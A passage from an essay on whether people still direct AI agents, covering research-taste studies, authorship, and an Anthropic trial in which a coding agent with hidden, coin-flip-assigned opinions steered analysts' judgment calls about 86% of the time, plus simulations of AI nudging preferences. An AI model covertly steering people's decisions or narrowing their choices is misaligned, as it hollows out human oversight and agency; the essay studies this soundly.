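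Authorship used to hide these distinctions. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, tells Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that being an author traditionally meant several things at once, such as having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions. Agents have separated these roles, and companies now credit papers in different ways. OpenAI now signs its mathematical papers with the company's name, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names people.

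### Research taste

AI researchers also talk about taste, meaning the ability to pick worthwhile questions and ideas before anyone has done the experiments. Taste involves both predicting whether an idea will work, which an experiment can later confirm or refute, and judging whether it would matter if it did.

Language models have done surprisingly well at predicting which research ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and tested whether a model could predict which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it search earlier papers. On ideas about language processing, it picked the winner 64.4% of the time, while a group of 25 experts did so 48.9% of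 the time, no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

The system needed the special training, since OpenAI's o3, a stronger model at the time, did no better than chance without it, even when it could search the same papers. The experts were also judging other people's ideas quickly, whereas Alpöge had spent decades with one problem. Still, if research taste came mainly from experience, the 25 experts would probably have done better than chance.

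People can also misjudge the ideas that machines propose. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a language model. Reviewers scored the model's ideas higher before the experiments, but afterward the scores for those ideas fell far more than the scores for the experts' ideas, and the advantage disappeared. The reviewers' difficulty in judging untested ideas fits the inconsistent ratings that researchers at Duke gave to the same idea a few weeks apart.

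Both experiments used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so they are better evidence about the experts than about current systems. They also test only prediction, and a method that beats its rival on every benchmark may still address a question that didn't need answering.

A few systems choose their own questions within a field. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), from the company Sakana AI, describes one that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers. Reviewers at a workshop scored one of its papers highly enough for acceptance. But people had given the system the workshop's theme, read its output and submitted the three papers they thought best. In the stack, the system took over every layer from specification down to verification, while people kept the top and bottom layers.

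### Google DeepMind's figures

AI companies are trying to use their models to build better ones. Google DeepMind published figures on this in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to say something different. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

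Both statements could be true. AI can help a great deal with work that people still direct, and one good training method that an agent finds may matter more than thousands of routine edits. But what the statements imply about speed is hard to reconcile, because a major factor in recent gains should have a visible effect. A company also has reasons to sound cautious in one setting and confident in another.

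The 88% is also less informative than it looks, because "steer or contribute" would cover both a researcher who invents a new method and an engineer who tells an agent to carry on. It doesn't separate changes that would have failed without the person from changes to which she merely contributed. Counting code changes also leaves out the earlier decision about which experiments were worth running on the company's computers. Agents can run hundreds of small experiments to lower a number, as Karpathy's autoresearch did, but somebody first has to decide that the number is worth lowering.

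### Choosing better or owning the question

People may choose the problems because they are better at choosing, or because it is up to them which questions to pursue. In the first case, a model that forecasts more accurately than people which problems will prove fruitful should take over the choice, while in the second, people would still decide and use even an accurate forecast only as advice.

The choice of a problem depends on both the chance of solving it and the value of a solution. Suppose a mathematician can spend a year on problem A, which she has a 50% chance of solving, or problem B, where her chance is 2%. If solving A is worth 2 to her and solving B is worth 200, A has an expected value of 1 and B of 4, so she should try B. A colleague with the same chances, who also values A at 2 but B at only 40, gets 0.8 for B and should try A. A better forecaster could correct the percentages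 for both mathematicians, but couldn't show that either should adopt the other's values.

The case for people is already weak if it rests on their ability to predict what will succeed. Twenty-five experts did no better than chance at forecasting which idea would win, and forecasters did badly on the Riemann hypothesis too. Mowshowitz recalls that as late as July 2026 they expected a proof in the 2040s. Claude did no better, giving a proof a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window shortly before the announcement. Anyone choosing problems by their chance of success would have avoided this one, but Alpöge had wanted to solve it since he was a student.

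The best evidence that some people choose better comes from Alpöge and Pagano, two exceptional mathematicians who each saw where a line of work should go next. In both cases, the agents had a large part in the proof that made them famous together. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment AI overtook them in mathematics. If he is right, this kind of guidance will be among the next things AI takes over, because it consists largely of noticing that two situations are alike, which Claude and Cogentic already do well.

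*Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (2026) studied 54 researchers who developed ideas with agents that proposed, wrote up and evaluated them, under low, medium or intensive human control. More control didn't steadily make the researchers feel better supported in being creative. Their effort shifted from having ideas to checking them, and they had to work out how far the results were their own. Because the study is about researchers' perceptions, it can't show which level of control produced the best science, but it suggests that a person can keep the right to choose and still be unsure what she has contributed.

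The clearest case of ownership is an ordinary paper, *Classification of torsion of elliptic curves over sextic fields* (2026). It discloses that GPT-6.1 Sol produced almost all of the mathematics in the first version of the proof, and that Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed it and drafted the manuscript. The author went through the paper line by line, rewrote most of it and takes full responsibility for it. The paper covers number systems of degree six, and the author already has AI-generated proofs that appear to settle degrees seven to ten. The author could post them all now but is holding back degrees seven to nine until the arguments make sense to a human reader, which means nobody else can use them yet.

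## Whether the person in the loop really decides

People who argue that agents need human direction assume that a person who approves an agent's work has used her own judgement, meaning that she has chosen between defensible options when the evidence and the rules don't settle the choice. She may instead defer to the agent, accepting its choice without making her own. Her approval looks the same either way, but if she defers, the work follows the agent's standard.

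Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Session records can't show how many of the users' decisions would have been different if Claude had recommended something else, so researchers have to vary the recommendations to find out.

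### An agent whose opinions came from a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a realistic problem. All of them had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with whether one thing causes another. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial set out to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

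The problem concerned an invented farming cooperative called Greenfields, which offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of the farms had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and its threshold was a rise in productivity of roughly 3% to 4%, but it hadn't defined productivity. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) lists four choices each analyst had to make to reach an estimate, and how often the analysts followed the agent on each.

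| Choice | Two defensible options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield for each dollar of operating costs | 92% |
| How much each farm counts | All farms equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare how farms changed after some of them enrolled, or compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
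| Which farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

The first choice, between yield per hectare and yield per dollar, could decide the result on its own. Suppose a farm grows 10 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000 and, after taking the advice, grows 10.5 tonnes at a cost of $1,050. Its yield per hectare has risen by 5%, which is above the board's threshold, but its yield per dollar hasn't changed. A cooperative short of land would care about the first figure and one short of cash about the second, and an analyst can't calculate which the board ought to want.

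For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point and make the strongest case the data allowed. It could not lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its opinions.

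### How often the analysts followed it

Across the four choices, the analysts matched the agent's opinion 86% of the time. If that opinion had made no difference, they would have matched it half the time by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues also compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The gap was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83.

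The two figures are consistent. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined 72% of the choices, and in the other 28% the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever way it fell. Half of that 28% matched the agent by chance, and adding that 14% to the 72% gives 86% agreement.

A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, and it mattered less. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069), which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The agent also didn't significantly increase how often analysts made a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate.

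But by the time an analyst reached the recommendation, her estimate was usually above or below the board's threshold. That left little for her to decide, and it would have left little for a manager who reviewed only the final recommendation. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted each analyst's recommendation from the coin flips for the four earlier choices. Among analysts who recommended either extending or discontinuing the service, the prediction was right 82% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time.

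Analysts often gave up a view they already had when the agent disagreed with it. In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent said anything about that choice. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed, and 6% when it agreed. 新智元 relays Tamkin's example of an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before he gave it to the agent. The agent wrote the code but argued against the plan on two choices. He replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

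### What the analysts thought had happened

Afterwards, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had picked each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 77% of the analysts repeated arguments that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had resisted at least once, with average scores of 71 and 73 out of 100.

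This doesn't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, though news reports said it did. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and someone convinced by an argument will naturally give the argument instead of naming the person who made it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

Professionals sometimes deny an influence that an experiment can detect. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the estate agents' valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this influence, while the estate agents largely insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. So asking a reviewer whether she decided independently isn't a reliable way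 to find out.

Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake either. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no view of her own had little reason to reject a good argument for one of them. A persuasive colleague might have had the same effect, but the trial had no human adviser for comparison. Whether or not the analysts behaved sensibly, the argument about direction depends on the person supplying part of the standard, and in this trial most of it came from a coin toss.

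### How far the result extends

Ordinary agents have leanings even without secret instructions to argue for one side. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned opinion, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. The trial doesn't show whether such an agent would argue as hard as one told to take a side. If it did, a hundred teams using the same model might reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. The researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in research on whether AI is safe, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

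The analysts also had less to draw on than many people who direct agents. They knew the statistics but were new to farming, and just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The data were artificial, and no real harvest depended on the answer. Ng, looking at his daughter's typing app, and Steinberger, reading a dull template, each had a stake in the result and his own reaction to it. People in that position may resist an agent more often. But IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably change how far the analysts followed the agent. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between novices and experts.

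Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result, but they did so after 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the main finding, because the coin flips were random and no reasonable choice of method would produce a 72-point gap if there were no effect. It would matter more for a borderline figure, such as the effect on the final recommendation. The direction of the switching result seems reliable, but 38 cases are too few to estimate how often people give way in general.

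### The analysts who worked without the agent

Eleven more analysts did the same task without AI. Graders who didn't know who had used the agent found serious errors of method or code in six of these 11 analyses (55%) and in three of the 50 that people had done with the agent (6%). The median analyst took 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

A gap in error rates that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. However, 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI. If so, they weren't assigned at random, and analysts who avoid AI may differ from the others in ways that affect their error rate, for example by having less recent practice at writing code. A group of 11 is also too small to give a precise rate, since six errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The comparison suggests that the agent helped a good deal, but it doesn't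 establish by how much.

Even if the agent caused the whole gap, the gap would show only that the agent prevented errors. Choosing yield per dollar over yield per hectare wasn't an error, so the graders had no reason to mark it down. An analyst could therefore gain a lot in execution and verification while losing her say in the plan. KIberblick similarly argues that software reviewers who look only for faults won't notice that the agent chose the database design, because the design may have none.

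### Why judgement gives way

One reason is that the agent usually states its opinion before the analyst takes any position, as it did in 77% of the decisions in the trial. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People given a first number or proposal adjust it instead of looking for an answer from scratch. The agent also supplied ready-made reasons and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

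Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of one's own search "automation bias". It can affect skilled people looking for something that is really there. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software, probably because unmarked areas looked safe to them, although six readers is a small group.

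Checking is also tiring. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed factory and cockpit operators whose main job had become watching a machine. She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour. She also saw a contradiction in the job, because a company installs the machine to do the work better than the operator and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the work well.

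Coding agents produce too much for anyone to read closely. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words for every prompt, and a typical session had about four prompts. At 240 words a minute, a user would need 40 minutes just to read the output of a typical session. The Greenfields trial can't show whether fatigue contributed to its result, since most analysts finished in little over an hour.

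The third reason is loss of skill, which is central to Bainbridge's paper. Operators take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest, but they have had little practice because the machine does the routine work. She pointed out that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have that experience.

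Some direct evidence of this now comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same months, including which patients the doctors examined without AI, so the study can't prove that the AI caused the drop.

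Randomised experiments give firmer evidence of cause, but over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to do arithmetic. Liu and colleagues think people had come to expect immediate answers, which would be a change in effort more than in skill.

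Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a trial of 52 developers in which those with AI help scored lower on a test of how well they understood the work, except for those who used the AI for explanations instead of handing the task over. Some of that difference may be due to the kind of developer who asks for explanations. Still, it suggests that the lower scores come from skipping the thinking, which a person can avoid while using the same tool.

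Fewer people may get the practice they need to review agents' work. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. If companies are mainly hiring fewer juniors, they will have fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, when they may be giving agents the most work.

### When people and AI do better together

A person who defers on some choices may still improve the result overall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the typical experiment, it would have been best to have either the person or the AI do the whole task.

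The results behind the average differed according to whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination tended to beat both. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. To improve on the AI, a person has to know which of its answers to overrule, and someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one doesn't know that. The fallible reviewer of the login page had the same problem, and blocked more good changes than bad ones once the agent was right often enough.

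Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI did better when creating something than when choosing from a fixed set of answers. This supports involving a person in the open-ended work that Steinberger and Ng describe. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when the systems were much weaker and few could act as agents. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI was already better than people.

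More recent evidence from real work suggests that a person's knowledge still makes a difference. Anthropic had a model rate how much expertise each Claude Code user showed in the task at hand, which need not involve programming expertise. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written a script. The model could verify success, for example through passing tests, in 15% of sessions with novices and 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or above. When sessions ran into trouble, 4% of those with novices and 15% of those with experts still ended in verified success.

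These comparisons took account of the type and value of the work, but the ratings of expertise and the judgements of success came from the same transcripts, so a user may look more expert because things are going well. The study also left out sessions that ran without a person, so it doesn't show what Claude would have achieved alone. The figures support the fairly modest claim that a user with a working knowledge of her field gets more from an agent than one without it, though deep mastery added little beyond that.

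### Testing the remedies

People are often advised to write down their own view before they ask the agent. In the Greenfields trial, the agent's opinion had less influence among analysts who had already stated a preference, but it still changed the outcome by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all the choices. Stating a view may not explain the difference, because analysts who spoke first may have cared more about the choice.

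Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea directly in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people who made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. People accepted wrong advice less often when the design made them think before relying on the AI, for instance by having them decide before they could see its advice. But people liked those designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. A company that adopts them should therefore expect its staff to look for ways around them.

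A person can also reduce the influence of an agent's prior beliefs by telling it more precisely what she wants to know. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examined agents that analysed health data, framed so that the natural conclusion either agreed with the model's prior beliefs or went against them. In the first case, which concerned alcohol, agents running on GLM-5.2 always reached the expected conclusion. In the second, they reached it 88 percentage points less often. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt said that the user wanted the total effect of the exposure on disease, and to 54 when it also pointed out that two of the measurements, follow-up visits and medication use, came after the exposure. Adjusting for something the exposure has changed can hide part of its effect, but only someone who knows the statistics would think to warn the agent about this.

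Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) thinks a carefully written instruction file can already make an agent point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The trial didn't test an agent that argued both sides, so it can't show how well this works.

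Research on debate between AI systems, such as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), gives some support. Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they couldn't read. People were right more often when two models argued for opposite answers than when one model argued for a single answer. However, those questions had correct answers, and a debate can help by exposing a false claim. Arguments for yield per hectare and for yield per dollar can both be accurate, so the analyst would still have to decide what matters. The agent would also have already limited the choice to the two options it presented.

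Reviewing fewer but more important decisions is more promising, because it also addresses fatigue. It is hard to know which decisions matter most, but in the Greenfields case the agent could work that out. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which an agent can run quickly. If 15 of the 16 put the benefit above the threshold, the choices hardly matter and the analyst can move on. If eight do, and all eight measure yield per hectare, that one choice settles the result and deserves her full attention. Turner wants to be able to explain how a conclusion would change under the alternatives before he puts his name to it, and these results would let him do so.

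Comparing alternatives works less well when nobody can list them. No agent could have run 16 versions of OpenClaw to find out which feature would change Steinberger's idea of the product. The agent also supplies the list, so an option it never considers won't be compared unless the analyst adds it.

Concentrating on the hardest decisions also worsens the loss of skill, because people learned by making the routine ones. Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. An analyst could likewise do a small share of her work without the agent and compare the results. That would take time and, if the 11 analysts at Greenfields are typical, lead to more mistakes, so she should choose work in which somebody can catch them.

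### Removing people or changing what they do

The trial could be used to argue that the company doesn't need the analysts, since they add little if they adopt the agent's view on most of the choices. People also have their own biases. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared coding agents with social scientists who had analysed the same data on immigration. The scientists' estimates shifted toward their own attitudes to immigration, but two agents' estimates barely changed when a prompt gave them an anti-immigration belief.

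Removing people may well be correct for tasks that have a right answer and that the agent clearly does better, as with the hotel reviews. But the Greenfields trial doesn't support removing them, because it didn't compare the agent working alone with the analysts and the agent working together. It also doesn't show that the agent's choices were better than the ones the analysts would have made, because the agent's choices were picked by coin toss.

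If the analyst were removed, the model would still have to choose what to count as productivity. It would use its default, which would probably be the same for a cooperative short of land as for one short of cash. The alcohol experiment showed that agents that resist one belief placed in a prompt can still have strong expectations from training.

The evidence gives more support to changing what people do. Companies Anthropic interviewed said that their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it, though all of them were Anthropic customers. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that organisations treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement. They suggest that teams decide which choices need such judgement and set aside time for them. A team that did this would stop asking people to approve everything, and would accept that the agent decides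 many matters.

Some choices would also move to a different person. At Greenfields, the board was the principal, and neither the analyst nor the agent knew what it meant by productivity. In a real cooperative, either of them could ask the board before anyone had seen an estimate. The board would need a few minutes to answer, and its answer would settle the choice on which the analysts followed the coin most often.

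## Whether people should decide even when machines judge as well

At Greenfields, asking the board made sense because the board knew its own aims better than the analyst or the agent did. Now suppose an agent knew its principal's aims as well as she did, could predict every choice she would make, and had taste as good as hers.

A novelist asks such an agent for her next book. It writes overnight the same novel, word for word, that she would have finished in two years. A furniture firm's owner hands the business to a similar agent, which sets every price and chooses every employee exactly as he would have.

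Neither of them would get better work by doing it themselves. Premise 4 is false for these agents, and incomplete instructions don't matter because the agents fill every gap correctly. If people should still decide, the reason must be something other than a better book or a more profitable firm. The main possible reasons are authority, responsibility, authorship and self-formation.

### Authority over ends

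The argument from authority is that people are entitled to set the goals they have to live with, and that predicting someone's choice is different from having her permission. If both claims are true, an agent acting on a perfect prediction still lacks permission, which only she can give.

Knowing what someone would choose doesn't give you the right to choose for them. For example, a man may know exactly how his wife will vote, but he still can't cast her ballot.

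But most decisions aren't like votes. If a friend who knows what you drink brings you a coffee, you don't complain that he didn't ask. The furniture maker may not care who sets the price of a chair, as long as it is the price he would have set. The firm still serves his goals, so it is hard to see what authority he has lost.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start interfering at any time. The furniture maker would be in a similar position if he couldn't overrule his agent, however well it matched his wishes. So the argument from authority establishes that he needs the power to overrule the agent, but not that he has to make the decisions himself.

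The argument may also give authority to more people than its defenders intend. The firm's employees live with its decisions too, so they should have some say in them. An agent with interests of its own might also have a claim. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, rules this out in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* by denying that AIs have any "innate preferences or underlying motivations". Large models do rank outcomes fairly consistently, but that alone doesn't show that they have anything at stake.

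### Someone to answer for the result

When work harms somebody, a person should be able to explain what happened, put it right and accept the blame. An agent can't do all of this, since it has nothing to lose. If only someone who made a decision can properly answer for it, a person has to decide.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the problem a "responsibility gap". He argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, so it is unfair to blame them for its actions, yet there is nobody else to blame. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, lists such gaps among the dangers of using agents in science. For example, an agent might design a medical study, analyse the data and make an error that leads a hospital to change a treatment. It could then seem unfair to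 blame either the researcher, who didn't make the error, or the company that built the agent, which had never heard of the study.

This argument is weak because it assumes that only the person who made a decision can answer for the result. An employer usually has to pay for damage a delivery driver causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained the driver carefully. A legislature could likewise make the furniture maker liable for whatever his agent does, so an injured customer would be compensated even though no person had made the decision.

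People can be compensated without learning what went wrong, though, and someone who signs for decisions she doesn't understand can't explain it to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Requiring a human signature can therefore make matters worse by directing blame at someone who had little control.

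The article in the *Hastings Center Report* also mentions that people may lose the insight and courage to challenge AI or become whistleblowers, a risk that liability can't remove. An employee who thinks a chair is unsafe can refuse to ship it or call a regulator. If an agent runs the firm exactly as its owner would, it also repeats any misconduct of his, and there may be no employee left to object. This is a good reason to involve people other than the principal, but not a reason for the principal himself to decide.

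### Work that matters because someone chose it

Paul Bakaus makes a design tool called Impeccable, which always requires the user to take part. "There is no auto, and there will be no auto," he told an audience at the AI Engineer World's Fair, according to Latent Space's *AIEWF Daily Dispatch*. He wants agents to do the laborious first 80% of a design and a person to return for the last 20% to add their taste and point of view. He would keep this arrangement even with better models, because he thinks people need purpose and want a role in what they create.

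One argument for having people decide is that some work has value partly because a particular person chose to make it that way. An identical work that the person didn't choose would lack that value. A novelist who let an agent decide whether a character dies might end up with the same sentences, but she couldn't truthfully tell her readers why she had let the character die. A bride might be disappointed to learn that an agent had written her father's wedding speech, even if he would have used the same words.

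This argument applies only to some kinds of work. People don't value a login page because a person chose its error message, and they buy chairs mostly to sit on. Another part of Bakaus's case is that working with an agent gives people a greater sense of ownership. But many of the Greenfields analysts felt ownership of recommendations that rested mostly on coin flips, so a tool could give its users that feeling while leaving them very little to decide.

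A person who steps in only for the last 20% of the work may also be too late to make it their own. Once an agent has decided what a page is for and how it is arranged, a designer who changes the colours adds little of her own. The early choices are often more personal, as they were when Steinberger was working out what OpenClaw should be.

If the user doesn't choose, the result may reflect someone else's taste. Nicole Brichtova, who works on Google's image and video tools, said at the same conference that a model's default style "ends up being us", meaning the teams that build it. This problem applies to current agents but not to the novelist's perfect agent.

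### Choosing as a way of forming preferences

People form some of their preferences by choosing, as the Las Vegas gamblers seem to have done. If it is valuable to keep developing one's own preferences, someone who hands over all her choices loses something even when she likes every result.

The thought experiment is less clear than it seemed, because predicting the novelist's choices perfectly doesn't tell the agent which second book to write. Two years of work on the first novel would have changed her. When she asks for another the next morning, the agent could write the book she would have written after those two years, which follows the taste of a woman she never became, or the one she would write as she is now, which leaves out whatever she would have learned.

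Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, makes a related argument in a white paper that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarises. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that a person has several competing selves. For example, a finance chief preparing to present her company's results wants to test her assumptions, but at midnight she wants to be rid of 17 open decisions. If she tells an agent to "clear the queue", it serves her tired self at the expense of her careful one. Even an agent that could perfectly predict what both selves would choose would still need a way to decide between them. Schrage also warns that every delegation affects which kinds of judgement people practise.

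In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that even a truthful AI that knows exactly what someone values can narrow what that person later chooses. They define agency as having worthwhile goals available in the future and being able to achieve them. To show how an AI could reduce agency, they ran simple simulations of a person making 10,000 choices among four actions.

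In the first simulation, all four actions are worth the same on average. The person picks at random, and the AI only watches, keeping a running estimate of what each action is worth.

| Chance of success | Reward for success | Average reward | How often the AI ranked the action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 18% |

The AI came to favour some actions because its estimates rose and fell with recent luck. This did no harm while the AI couldn't influence the person. In another simulation, which had no AI, the value of each action to the person drifted at random, and she continued to choose all four about equally often.

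Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever action it estimated she valued most and slightly raised how much she valued it. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but she ended up choosing the same action almost every time.

Such small nudges can matter because random changes mostly cancel out. If each random change moves a value one unit up or down, 10,000 of them typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. The same number of nudges, each 1/200 of a unit and all in the same direction, move it 50 units. Each nudge also makes the AI more likely to recommend the same action again.

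The simulated person received a larger total reward than she had without the AI, because the remaining action had become more valuable to her. Asking whether she was satisfied would therefore not have revealed that her choices had narrowed. But the simulation assumes that the effect of every nudge lasts. The preference shifts in Simon's experiments soon faded, and influence that fades so quickly might never build up. An agent that advises someone all day might renew its influence faster than it fades, but the simulations can't show whether it would.

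Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to treat the preservation of agency as a separate objective. Their formula scores an action by

K′ = Σ Uᵢ · f(gᵢ)

Here f(gᵢ) is the worth of goal i after the action. Uᵢ is 1 if that worth has stayed the same or risen, and a penalty weight, ζᵢ, if it has fallen. The weight doesn't stop a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another, although it is meant to. Suppose someone has three goals worth 4, 3 and 3, and an action raises the first to 9 and reduces the third to 0. The score rises from 10 to 12 whatever the penalty weight, because the formula multiplies that weight by zero. A better formula would subtract an amount based on the size of the loss. If it subtracted 2 for each point lost, the score would be 6 and the action would count as harmful.

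A reader of the online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* objected that wanting agency is itself a human value, so an AI that learned people's values would learn to protect it. The summary's author replied that human values are flexible, so agency needs to take priority over them. The reply makes sense, because an agent that can change what people want could also make them care less about choosing. But Mitelut and colleagues also think people judge their own agency poorly, and conclude that AI systems should increasingly judge it for them. That would take an important decision away from the people whose agency the researchers hope to protect.

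Even if Schrage and Mitelut are right about the danger, people don't have to form themselves through everything they do. The furniture maker could stop setting prices and learn the cello, which might develop his judgement more than another decade of setting them. The argument from self-formation is therefore a reason to make real choices somewhere in one's life, but not necessarily in any particular piece of work.

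### Handing the decision over

A person with authority may also delegate it. The novelist asked for the book, and the furniture maker chose to give up running his firm. Stopping them to protect their authority would override a decision they were entitled to make. Delegation also weakens the arguments from authorship and self-formation, since the novelist may know what she is giving up and prefer to spend the two years with her children.

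I think this objection succeeds against any general duty to decide for oneself.

It is weaker where the principal can't take the decision back, doesn't know what she has handed over, or affects people who never agreed to the arrangement.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discussed the power to take a decision back. He argued that nobody can use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". The furniture maker may change his mind in ten years, but an irrevocable handover would hold him to his earlier choice. A legal right to resume control isn't enough if he has forgotten how to use it. Horthy ran into this problem with the code he had stopped reading.

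A principal also needs to know which decisions she is delegating. The Greenfields analysts asked for help with an analysis, and few of them probably meant to hand over the decision about how to define productivity. Schrage proposes an "Agent Charter" that would state whose interests an agent represents, what it may decide alone and what it must refer to a person. His "Reflective Escrow" would hold a proposed decision and the reasons for it until someone had reviewed them. The finance chief's charter could let the agent approve travel expenses overnight but require it to hold a new sales forecast for review in the morning.

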